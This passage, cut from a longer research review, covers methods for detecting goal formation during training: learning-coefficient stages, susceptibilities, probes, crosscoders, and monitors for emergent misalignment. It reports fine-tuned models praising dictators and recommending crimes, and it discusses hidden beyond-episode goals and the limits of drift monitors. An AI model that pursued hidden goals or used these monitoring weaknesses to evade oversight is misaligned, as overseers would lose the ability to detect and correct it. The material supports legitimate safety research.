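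The regression model also had five stages. In LR1, up to step 1,000, it learned to ignore the earlier pairs and predict a value near zero, which is the best guess without them. In LR2, up to step 40,000, it learned to infer the rule. Through LR3 and LR4, up to step 320,000, it kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on those with unusually large inputs. In the same period, many weights in its final normalization layer, which rescales activations before the output, went to zero. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the large fall in the LLC, because the output no longer depends on many of the parameters. They found no significant change in LR5.

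### How good is the match?

The last stage of each model has no known counterpart, and in the language model that stage covers two-thirds of training. The evidence for LM1 and LR1 is behavioral. A new kind of head was forming during LM3, but this doesn't explain why the LLC fell during that stage. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may be responsible, but they leave the question open.

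They also looked for the changes after they had drawn the boundaries. A researcher who can choose among many measurements has a good chance of finding one that changes in any given stage, particularly when the stages are long. This is less of a concern for the induction circuit, because Olsson and colleagues had already described it and how to measure it in 2022. The induction circuit also has the best causal evidence. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the circuit could form within one layer, one-layer models learned to use earlier text in a way they otherwise never did, and deeper models went through the transition earlier than they otherwise did. This shows that the circuit produces the behavior, but it doesn't test whether forming the circuit changes the LLC.

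Repeat runs support the division into stages. Hoogland and colleagues trained each model five times with different starting parameters and data orders. All five language models went through LM1 to LM4, and all five regression models went through LR1 to LR5 with very little variation. In three of the five language models, however, the procedure split LM5 into further stages. These could be real changes that nobody has identified, or noise, which is high in LLC estimates late in training.

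For the regression model, the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian revealed only one of the four boundaries, whereas two are clearly visible in the loss curve. From about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the LLC was still rising, and from about step 120,000 it rose while the LLC was falling.

This comparison is a weaker test of the LLC than it seems. Directions of high curvature dominate both Hessian statistics but get almost no extra weight in an LLC estimate. Much of the disagreement could come from that difference in weighting rather than from degeneracy that the Hessian misses. A better comparison would calculate the LLC estimate that curvature alone predicts, as Ji and colleagues later did for Pythia-1B, and check whether the boundaries remained.

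### Which heads changed

A whole-model LLC can show that something changed but not where. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) computes a refined LLC for each of the 16 attention heads in the same language model. The researchers had classified the heads independently of the LLC, by what each attends to and what the model predicts worse without it. Besides the heads of the induction circuit, they found a large group of multigram heads, which help to predict common sequences of tokens, including sequences with gaps.

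The heads' curves were similar early in training and then separated. A standard clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape alone, and the groups matched the head types. In the second layer, heads with a higher refined LLC tended to have memorized more multigrams, while heads with a lower one tended to follow simple rules such as induction or bracket matching.

Measuring the refined LLC on different data gave a sharper test. The two induction heads had nearly identical values on ordinary text, but one had a much higher value on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted from this that the head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then disabled each head to see where the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher value, the affected passages had more punctuation and special characters. In this case the LLC indicated a structural difference before anyone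 had looked for it, but the difference was between two heads in a trained model, and the prediction was not about a future change.

Wang and colleagues also computed refined LLCs on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simpler multigrams. During LM3, these values began to fall for the multigram heads in the first layer and to rise for heads in the second. This was part of their evidence for a previously unknown circuit in which heads in different layers work together on multigrams. The whole-model LLC, which fell during LM3, did not show this difference between layers.

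Barez and colleagues caution that refined LLCs are expensive to estimate and that researchers have so far demonstrated the approach only on toy models.

### Susceptibilities

Estimating a refined LLC on code requires sampling on code. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to estimate how a component would respond to a small shift in the data without sampling on the shifted data. The idea comes from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility is its response to a weak magnetic field.

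Let φ be the rise in the loss when only one component's parameters move away from the checkpoint. Mix a small fraction *h* of new data, such as code, into the training distribution. The local posterior shifts slightly, and so does the average of φ. The susceptibility χ is the rate of this change at *h* = 0, divided by nβ:

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

Here L is the loss on the original data and L′ the loss on the new data. The covariance on the right involves only the original posterior, so a researcher can draw SGLD samples around the checkpoint once for each component and reuse them to calculate the response to any number of data shifts. Because the average of φ is closely related to the refined LLC, Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC as the data changes.

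The new data can be as small as one token in one context. Suppose that when changes to a head's parameters raise the overall loss, they also tend to make "cat" less likely after "the cat sat and the". The covariance is then positive and the susceptibility negative, which suggests that the head helps to predict "cat" there. A positive susceptibility would suggest that the head makes "cat" less likely.

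Baker and colleagues calculated these values in the same 3-million-parameter model for 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a table of numbers varies most. The first direction was nearly uniform across heads and reflected where words begin and end. It accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The second direction separated all the heads in the induction circuit from all the others in four independently trained models.

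Recovering the circuit without specifying it in advance is a success, but the second direction accounts for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. The researchers also knew the circuit beforehand, so they could recognise it. Someone searching an unfamiliar network for a goal would have to interpret directions that explain this little variance without knowing what to look for. Baker and colleagues name the quality of the sampling as the main limitation, because nobody understands well how the SGLD settings affect the values.

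The method has also found structure that nobody was looking for. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) plotted the susceptibilities as a two-dimensional map at four checkpoints, so that tokens the heads treat alike lie close together. At the end of LM1, the map showed little separation between kinds of token. Over LM2 and LM3, the kinds separated rapidly, and some of the tokens for spaces and line breaks formed a separate group. The researchers connect this group with counting spaces. Earlier studies of the model had missed it. It is important partly because the model's tokenizer leaves many spaces as separate tokens.

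If the two bookkeeping models had different susceptibilities on the ledgers, that would show that they compute the same accounts differently. To identify which model aims at the payments, we would need data on which the two goals call for different actions, and a reason to think the response reflects pursuit of the payments and not just knowledge of them.

### Sharp totals from gradual parts

A reliable jump in a whole-model measurement can occur without a jump in any component. Barez and colleagues describe work by Singh and colleagues (2024), who found in controlled settings that many attention heads developed induction-like behavior gradually. The heads' contributions mostly added together, and the sharp change appeared only in their combined effect.

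A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose ten heads each add a score between 0 and 1 to the right answer, and the model's probability of giving that answer is 1/(1 + exp(5 − total)). Let every head's score rise steadily from 0 to 1. As each score goes from 0.4 to 0.6, the probability rises from 27% to 73%. Nearly half of the improvement happens in a fifth of the time, although no head switches on or changes faster during that period.

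Plateaus have a similar weakness. Hoogland and colleagues treat them as moments when the model has settled, but the total LLC also has zero slope whenever rises in some components cancel falls in others. A peak in the LLC curve may reflect only this cancellation. The two layers in LM3 move in opposite directions, though this was measured on different data, so such cancellation is a realistic possibility.

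Important structure can also form without a visible stage of its own. During LM2, the heads that would later make up the induction circuit began to read and write the same information before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably changed. Hoogland and colleagues found this with a separate measure of how the heads' weights fit together. They expect only large-scale changes to affect the LLC enough to produce plateaus on either side. A goal that made little difference to the training loss could easily form without producing these plateaus.

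### Detection before and after the fact

In all of these studies, researchers analyzed training runs that had already finished. Barez and colleagues judge the evidence for the LLC to be largely retrospective and write that nobody has yet shown that a transition can be predicted before it occurs. The stage procedure is also retrospective, because classifying a checkpoint as a plateau requires the part of the curve that comes after it.

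For the autoencoder, the theory gave the sample size at which the posterior would switch from one solution to the other, but the calculation used the exact loss and LLC of both. We can't do the same calculation for a transformer in mid-training, because no one knows which solution comes next or what its LLC will be.

Other internal measurements suggest that early warning may be possible. Chen and colleagues (2024), a different group from the autoencoder study, found that attention patterns reflecting grammar formed in a language model before it improved on a grammar test. Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all such demonstrations are retrospective too. Researchers usually learn what to measure by taking apart the finished mechanism, then apply the measurement to earlier checkpoints. This would be hard for a goal that has never appeared before.

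Forecasting from smaller models has progressed further. Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task and measured how much earlier the ability to do it appeared. They could then predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Their method requires a researcher to name the ability in advance, whereas measuring the LLC does not.

To test the LLC prospectively, researchers would fix the sampler settings, smoothing and tolerance before training began, use only the checkpoints available so far, and record each alarm before anyone examined the model's behavior. They would have to count false alarms as well as successes, and the unexplained subdivisions of LM5 suggest that some alarms would be false. The test would take little compute for a model with 3 million parameters.

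## Can probes at successive checkpoints show which goal has formed?

Researchers can use a jump in the LLC to detect a change they weren't looking for, but not to identify what changed. To use a probe, they choose a property in advance, such as the direction in which a game-playing agent will push a box, and test whether the probe can decode it from the model's activations. Repeating the test at each checkpoint gives a curve of how well the probe decodes that property over training. The researchers still have to show that the curve reflects what the model has learned rather than what the probe has learned, and that the property is part of a goal.

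### How a linear probe works

The simplest probes are linear. Let g be the vector of activations that a network produces at some layer for a given input. The probe has a weight vector w for each class k, and it gives that class the score

ℓₖ = wₖ · g

The probability of class k is exp(ℓₖ) divided by the sum of exp(ℓⱼ) over all classes j. A researcher runs the network on many inputs whose class is known, then adjusts the probe's weights until its probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The network's parameters stay fixed.

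Suppose the bookkeeping model had only two activations at some layer, and a probe had weights (1, 0) for "accounts" and (0, 1) for "payments". Activations of (2, −1) would give scores of 2 and −1, and so a probability of about 95% for "accounts". Now suppose further training swaps the order in which the network stores the two numbers and adjusts the next layer to match. The network still computes the same outputs, but its activations are now (−1, 2), and the same probe gives a probability of about 95% for "payments".

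### Frozen and retrained probes

A frozen probe, fitted at one checkpoint and applied to others, can indicate a change of goal when only the model's encoding of the goal has changed. A probe retrained at each checkpoint would adapt to the new encoding, but its successes at two checkpoints may rest on different information. It may also learn to solve the task itself, working out the answer from details of the input that survive in the activations.

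Frozen probes can fail quickly as the model keeps training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes matched to a model still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. Rotating the activations back undid only about half of the drift. Undoing all of it also required stretching or skewing the activations along 16 to 64 dimensions.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compares the two kinds of probe during reinforcement learning on a coding reward. Both probes started at a score of 0.864. The frozen probe fell to 0.714 and the retrained probe to 0.792, so retraining recovered about half of the loss. The paper warns against using the difference between the two scores to measure how much the representation rotated and how much information it lost.

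Sometimes a model update leaves a probe able to separate two classes but makes its threshold wrong. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines safety probes before and after such updates, using AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Retraining typically changed AUROC by no more than 0.01, so the classes were still as easy to separate, but the frozen probe's threshold gave the wrong rate of false alarms. Restandardizing the activations helped, mostly by re-estimating their average. A shift in the average activation could therefore push a frozen goal probe over its threshold even if no new goal had formed.

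Other probes transfer well between checkpoints. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship transferred between base models and their post-trained versions with little loss if they read activations at the text itself. At the final position, where the model forms its answer, even probes trained and tested on the same version did worse on post-trained models than on base models, for at least one set of texts in four of six model families. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to predict benchmark results. One design, fitted at step 200,000 of pretraining, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 at the last checkpoint, while another fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

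Running both kinds of probe is therefore worthwhile. If the frozen probe fails and the retrained one succeeds, the representation has probably moved, unless the retrained probe has learned the task on its own. If both fail, the information may be gone or may no longer be linearly encoded. If a frozen probe suddenly starts to succeed, the model may have acquired the property, or its activations may have shifted to match the probe.

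### Controls

Several checks help distinguish what a network represents from what a probe can learn. The first is to shuffle the labels and refit the probe. The new probe should do no better than chance on examples it has not seen. If it does better, information has probably leaked from the training examples into the test. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) kept all prompts that shared a noun or a pair of names on the same side of the train-test split. Their shuffled-label probes stayed below 56% accuracy on tasks with two answers.

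Another check is to probe an untrained network. A network with random parameters still preserves much of its input, so a probe may detect anything that is obvious in the input. Only the improvement over this baseline is evidence of learning. He et al. also trained probes on the prompt's tokens alone to test whether surface features would have been enough.

Neither check shows that the network uses the information. To test this, researchers add a multiple of the probe's weight vector for class k to the activations, g′ = g + α·wₖ, and see whether behavior changes as it should if the network now represented class k. They compare the result with the effect of adding random vectors of similar length, because a large enough change to the activations in any direction can disrupt a network.

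A leading signal is an internal measurement that changes before the corresponding behavior does. He and colleagues show that a probe can lead behavior because the model cannot yet express what it has encoded. A language model turns its last hidden state into scores for each token through a matrix called the readout, which must also be learned during training. After "The keys to the cabinet", the hidden state of Pythia-1B at step 1,000 favored the incorrect "is" when combined with its own readout, but the correct "are" when combined with the final checkpoint's readout. In small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned, a faster readout closed the gap between probe and output sooner. The delay could be longer for goals, since a network may represent an outcome long before any part of it selects actions by that outcome, if any part ever does.

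### Plans in a Sokoban agent

McGrath and colleagues (2022) probed AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, for human chess concepts at successive points in training. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) later made the most complete use of this method on an agent, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They asked whether the agent had learned to plan, and they added interventions to the probing.

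Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. A careless push can make the level unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. The agent was "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of how the game works. Its network had three layers and ran three rounds of computation before each move. Each layer kept 32 activations for each square of the board.

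Bush and colleagues probed for two concepts for each square. The first is whether the agent will step onto the square later in the episode and, if so, in which direction. The second is whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction. Each concept has five classes: up, down, left, right and never. The labels come from the agent's later actions, so the probe has to predict behavior from earlier activations.

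The probes had only 160 weights and received only the activations for the square in question. For box pushes, the second layer's probes had F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. Baseline probes given the raw contents of the square scored zero for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. Adding the eight surrounding squares raised the scores for up and down to only about 0.4. The agent's activations therefore held much more information about its future than a linear probe could extract from the nearby squares.

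To find out when this developed, Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million transitions (single moves in the game) over the first 50 million of the agent's 250 million training transitions. They trained new probes at each checkpoint. Reusing the same probes throughout would have been a poor choice, because the correct answers depend on the agent's behavior, which changes as it learns. Both concepts became readable mostly early in this period, though scores at 50 million transitions were still somewhat lower than those of the finished agent.

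Planning behavior appeared at about the same time. To test for it, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved. Across checkpoints, this gain correlated strongly with the probe scores, and the agent reliably benefited from the extra time only once the two concepts were well formed.

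This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because many things improve early in training and any two of them will be correlated across checkpoints. The probe's labels also depend on the agent's future moves, which are hard to predict from any activations while the agent still moves erratically. Probe scores could therefore rise simply because the agent became more consistent. To avoid much of this problem, Bush and colleagues can compare the plans they decoded after the first and fifteenth extra rounds at each checkpoint. The agent's ability to improve its plan over these rounds also appeared early, and it grew along with the gain in levels solved. Both plans come from the same checkpoint, so general consistency can't explain the difference between them.

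The interventions are stronger evidence. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a longer one that the agent would normally ignore. They added the "never" vector to the squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In 200 levels the routes were for the agent to walk, and in another 200 they were for it to push a box along.

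| Layer | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors usually succeeded about 30% of the time, though this varied widely between vectors. Without this comparison, researchers could easily mistake disrupting the agent's behavior for controlling it. The trained vectors did much better and could also improve the agent's play. In another set of 200 levels, the agent habitually pushed a nearby box onto a target, blocking a corridor it still needed. Without intervention it solved none of them, but suitable interventions let it solve levels of this kind.

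These interventions show what the representations do in the finished agent. For the earlier checkpoints, the correlation is still the only evidence that the agent used these representations.

The decoded plans connected boxes to targets even in levels with five or six boxes and in levels where the agent was absent. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the agent formed another. It is reasonable to call this goal structure, because the plans lead to one outcome across varied situations and affect what the agent does. However, the probes decode routes, and the same routes can serve different goals. An agent that aimed to get boxes onto targets would plan identically to one that aimed only to finish the level, because getting every box onto a target finishes a Sokoban level. Goal misgeneralization, in which a capable agent pursues in new situations a goal that matched the intended one only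 in training, arises from this kind of overlap. To tell the two agents apart, a researcher would need levels in which the goals require different pushes.

### Reading subgoals from models of other agents

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict the moves of expert agents crossing a 7 × 7 grid, a small equivalent of the text prediction on which language models are first trained. Each expert visited colored squares in a set order, which the researchers divided into four possible subgoals, each a pair of colors. The training data contained no subgoal labels, so the model had to infer where an expert was heading from its moves.

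The researchers fitted linear probes at every layer to models trained for 16,000 to 256,000 steps. Accuracy rose from about 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network. Random guessing among the four equally common subgoals would give 25%. Perfect accuracy may be impossible because an expert's first few moves can be consistent with several destinations. The probes assigned more probability to the right subgoal as an episode went on.

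Probe accuracy near the output layer fell for models trained beyond 100,000 steps. A plausible but unestablished explanation is that the last layer specializes in producing the next move, and once the network has worked out that move, it no longer needs to keep the destination in an easily readable form. The network as a whole probably still represented the subgoal, because the researchers could generally steer models trained for longer more successfully to new sequences of subgoals. Someone who probed only the last layer might have concluded that the model was losing its subgoals while they were becoming more useful in other layers.

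The researchers steered the model by inserting a small linear controller for each subgoal, which changed the activations between two layers. When they switched the controllers on in the right order, the model completed sequences that were longer than those in its training data and in a new order. The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could read the subgoals from the middle through the last layer. So a goal may not have the most influence at the layer where it is easiest to read. Because the controllers were trained on examples of the desired behavior, they may have supplied part of the goal-seeking.

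The subgoals in this study belonged to the experts. The model represented where an expert was going because accurate prediction requires it, and it pursued a destination of its own only when a controller made it do so. A language model reading a novel must similarly keep track of the characters' aims, so a probe that finds an aim in its activations does not by itself show whether the aim is the model's or a character's.

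### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Crosscoders can avoid the choice between frozen and retrained probes. They extend the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large dictionary of features, with only a few active on any input. A crosscoder fits one dictionary to all the chosen checkpoints together, whereas autoencoders fitted separately at two checkpoints produce two unrelated dictionaries.

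Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to follow grammar through pretraining. For a given text, let x_c be the activations at checkpoint c. The crosscoder computes one shared set of feature strengths f and then reconstructs each checkpoint's activations from it:

f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c · x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c · f + b_c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. E_c and D_c are the encoding and decoding matrices for checkpoint c, and b and b_c are constants. Training reduces the reconstruction error and penalizes the use of many features. Each checkpoint has its own decoding matrix, so the same feature can point in a different direction at each checkpoint. If a feature's column in D_c is close to zero, the feature is effectively absent from checkpoint c.

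Bayazit and colleagues measured a feature's effect by estimating how much setting it to zero would change the model's preference for a correct verb form over an incorrect one. They then divided the effect at each checkpoint by the sum across checkpoints, ignoring signs. Effects of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.12 at three checkpoints would become shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. We can tell from these shares when a feature mattered most, but not whether its effect was ever large.

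Bayazit and colleagues applied this to three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. Pythia's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from near chance after 128 million tokens of training to above 90% after 4 billion. Between 1 billion and 286 billion tokens, features for particular word fragments lost importance. One responded to the ending "-ans", as in "vans", and the shares of its effect at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens were 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15. A detector for plural nouns that refer to people had its largest share, 0.68, at 4 billion, while a preposition detector had almost all of its effect at the end. They describe the pattern as a progression from specific tokens to more abstract concepts.

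A feature's importance didn't always move in one direction. The shares for a "man" feature were 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 at the three checkpoints, so it nearly vanished and then returned. If features involved in goals behave the same way, their absence at one checkpoint would be poor evidence that training had removed a goal.

The method suits retrospective study because the shared code f takes in activations from all the chosen checkpoints, so a researcher has to fit a new crosscoder to include later ones. The causal measure also needs questions with a right and a wrong answer. Grammar benchmarks supply thousands of sentences that need "is" or "are". For the bookkeeping models, a researcher would need cases where accurate accounts and control of the payments call for different answers, and models that would answer according to their goals.

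### Goals and time horizons in language models

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probes GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, during a navigation task. The best probe decoded the next move with 66% accuracy and the next five moves with 7.3%, compared with 25% and about 0.1% for random guessing among four moves. The study also varied the probe's size to check that the probe wasn't solving the task itself. Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because successive moves toward a destination tend to repeat, so a probe that learned only to predict another move in the same direction would beat it.

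The best causal evidence comes from Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave models coding problems with several sub-tasks and found that the outputs of a small set of attention heads encode the next subgoal. When they transplanted this encoding into the model's processing of a program in another language, the model carried out the same operation with different tokens. This is close to what goal structure requires, because the representation specifies an outcome but not how to reach it.

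These subgoals came from the instructions. Sen Sharma and colleagues describe an account in which the model frequently rereads the goal in the task specification, compares it with the progress visible so far, and works on what remains. If that is how language models usually work, the attention heads carry whatever goal the prompt supplies. The bookkeeper's interest in the payments would come from training and not appear in any prompt, so a probe for goals copied from the prompt might miss it.

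Two other papers study models' preferences between the short and long term. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) locates this preference in a model's internals and shifts it in both directions by changing activations. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) finds a "temporal-horizon" direction in Qwen3-32B by comparing short-term and long-term answers to the same question. It uses 500 questions that explicitly mention time and 300 that don't. The second set should prevent the direction from merely detecting words like "years". But the paper notes that long-term answers also tend to be more systemic, preventive and abstract, so the direction may partly reflect a style of advice. Finding a direction that separates these answers also doesn't show that the model has a long-term goal, since a model can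 recommend saving for retirement without having one.

### What a probe for beyond-episode goals would need

A literature search found no probe for beyond-episode goals, though one may exist. To build one, researchers would first need models they can label as having such goals. They can train a probe for evaluation awareness by labeling each input as a test or not, but labeling text wouldn't work here, because models with and without a beyond-episode goal can produce the same text. The obvious source of positive cases is model organisms, which researchers deliberately train to have a property they want to study. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a good model organism must reliably show the target behavior, keep its general abilities, and produce outputs and activations without obvious artificial signs. Its review of earlier work suggests that researchers have often checked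 little besides the target behavior.

Researchers would need many such models. With only one model that has the goal and one that doesn't, a probe could tell them apart by any trace that fine-tuning left behind, even if it were trained on ten thousand activations. The controls should include models with equally strong goals that end within the episode. Researchers would then have to test the probe on models made with training procedures that were absent from the probe's training data.

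Retraining a probe at each checkpoint requires labels at each checkpoint. In Sokoban, the agent's later moves supplied them. For a hidden goal, nobody knows which checkpoints have the goal, because that is what the probe is meant to find out. The probe would have to be trained on model organisms, then frozen and applied to a different model that is still changing, which makes drift much harder to rule out.

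The probe would also have to separate a beyond-episode goal from talk of the future. A bookkeeper that aims at accurate accounts might write a ten-year forecast because someone asked for it, while the one that aims at the payments might spend the day reconciling invoices without mentioning next week. A useful probe would respond to the second bookkeeper and not the first, and would ignore the ambitions of any persona the model was playing. A probe that looked only for long time horizons would miss some beyond-episode goals, because if training rewards only the next minute, a goal about the next hour is already beyond the episode. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* sets a useful standard for probes of values that a program computes. The model must produce the target internally, and the target must be testable in behavior and must not appear on the surface of the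 prompt. Most of the instruments the paper tested on such values did not beat a simple baseline when the model made errors.

The final test is whether the direction causes the behavior. If it does, weakening it in a model organism should make the organism stop giving up immediate reward for a later gain, even in situations unlike those used to train the probe. The organism should still forecast, plan and answer questions about the future as well as before. Otherwise, the intervention may only have damaged its ability to think ahead. Strengthening the direction is less informative, because it could give a model a goal it did not have. The comparison should also include random directions, as the Sokoban results show. Even a successful test would establish causation only in the model organisms, where researchers installed the goal. The probe's usefulness on an ordinary training run would depend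 on how closely a goal that arises by accident resembles an installed one.

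## What changes inside a language model when fine-tuning makes it broadly misaligned?

To test a detector for goals, researchers need models that changed at a known point in training. The closest case in language models is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. The measured rate depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected and 6% on 48 that they had registered in advance.

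These models develop a tendency to give harmful answers to many kinds of question. This emergent misalignment is not evidence of goal structure, still less of a goal that extends beyond the episode, because the usual test scores each answer separately, and a model could tell one user to rob a bank and insult the next without pursuing any outcome. It is still useful for studying how to detect goal formation, because nobody trains the broad behavior directly and researchers can test successive checkpoints to find out when it began.

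### When the misalignment appears

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) provides the most detailed checkpoint evidence. The researchers fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, using LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them. Each run on insecure code took about 40 steps, and they saved about eight checkpoints per run. At each checkpoint, the model completed 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each, and another model scored the completions. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a checkpoint as misaligned if it scored significantly worse than a copy of the same model trained on secure code.

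Only two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds. Three others did so with one seed, for a total of seven misaligned runs. By the last safe checkpoint, these runs had completed an average of 93% of their learning of the insecure-code task. In five of the seven, the figure was at least 90%, so a developer could have stopped there and avoided the misalignment while losing little of the task learning. In the other two, it was 75% and 87%. The last safe checkpoint came between steps 8 and 36.

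These dates are approximate. "Safe" means only that the difference from the twin was not statistically significant, so a small rise in misalignment could have begun earlier. The run also lasted only 40 steps, and Schreiber and Goldstein describe saving a checkpoint every five, although the safe steps they list are all multiples of four. With either spacing, the onset could be several steps from the recorded date.

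The delay also depends on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after only 38.6% of the task learning, and stopping early never prevented this while keeping 90% of that learning. They attribute this to overlap between the task and the misalignment test, since reckless medical advice is already close to the harmful answers the test measures. Insecure code overlaps less with the test, and broad misalignment can appear after the model has nearly learned the task, when a developer tracking only task progress would see no sign of it.

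Arnold and Lörch (2025) used the model's outputs to measure the transition. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary of that work, loss of alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behavior and came last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. An alarm based on the overall change in a model's outputs would mostly respond to style.

### A sharp turn in a small adapter

If misalignment appears late in fine-tuning, internal measurements might reveal warning signs before it does. Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for such signs in the simplest setting they could build, a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, which consists of two vectors. They reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes, along with a rotation of the vectors and a spike in gradient size.

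Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, retested both signals. To measure rotation at step t, they took the vector's position v five steps earlier and five steps later and calculated

cos(v(t+5) − v(t), v(t−5) − v(t))

If the vector is moving in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and the result is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model, was trained on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again.

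Rotation spiked around step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases. The only clear spike in the gradient was also near step 200, and the researchers judged it spurious. They found that the internal signals did not consistently track misalignment. They also describe the misalignment rate as jumping as soon as training on risky advice began, which would mean the rotation came after the behavior changed. These results come mainly from one model and one dataset, so they don't refute the original observation. But a warning signal has to be repeatable to be useful, and the rotation spike appeared in only one phase of the training run.

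Rao and colleagues' behavioral results were also fragile. At first, the model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and then resist becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the model could be misaligned a second time. An internal signal that matched the first recovery might have reflected a change in answer length.

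### A direct test of early warning

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared when an internal alarm went off with when the misaligned behavior appeared. They used the model before fine-tuning to find a direction d for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, they wrote system prompts telling the model to show it and others telling it to do the opposite. The direction d is the difference between the average activations in the two conditions, scaled to length 1.

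Every ten training steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and averaged the activations at one layer. If h₀ is this average before fine-tuning and hₖ is the average at checkpoint k, the drift along a trait is

Δs = (hₖ − h₀) · d

Nghiem and colleagues divided each of the seven drifts by the length of h₀ and entered the results into a statistical model, which they had fitted on other fine-tuning datasets to estimate the rate of misaligned answers. An estimate above 6% set off the alarm.

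They tested the alarm on 468 checkpoints from 36 runs, with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three datasets not used for fitting. The alarm missed 1.8% of the checkpoints whose measured rate was above 6%, and it flagged 2.0% of the others. In 20 of the 24 runs that became misaligned, it went off at or before the checkpoint where the behavior crossed the threshold. But the average lead was 0.4 steps and the median was zero, which is practically simultaneous given that checkpoints were ten steps apart.

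The monitor's design explains most of this. Nghiem and colleagues fitted it to the current misalignment rate, so a perfect version would cross the threshold at the same checkpoint as the behavior, and any earlier alarm would count as false. To get early warning, they would have to fit it to the rate some steps later. The monitor is still valuable as a less resource-intensive substitute for behavioral testing, because developers can use it to decide when to run the full tests.

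Drift alone could also easily mislead. A single direction accounted for 78.6% of the variation in drift between runs, and it combined lower harmlessness and helpfulness with higher power-seeking. In Llama and Gemma, harmless training on mathematics moved the activations in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. The size of the drift was not enough either, since two Llama runs that had drifted equally far gave misaligned answers 4.0% and 29.2% of the time. Telling them apart required all seven traits. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the drift reached its full size by step 10, so its size no longer indicated how far the misalignment had progressed.

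The power-seeking component is a direction that comes from the difference between system prompts, so it may reflect which character the model is portraying. Movement along it doesn't show that the model is seeking power or starting to form a goal.

### A lead measured in bad data

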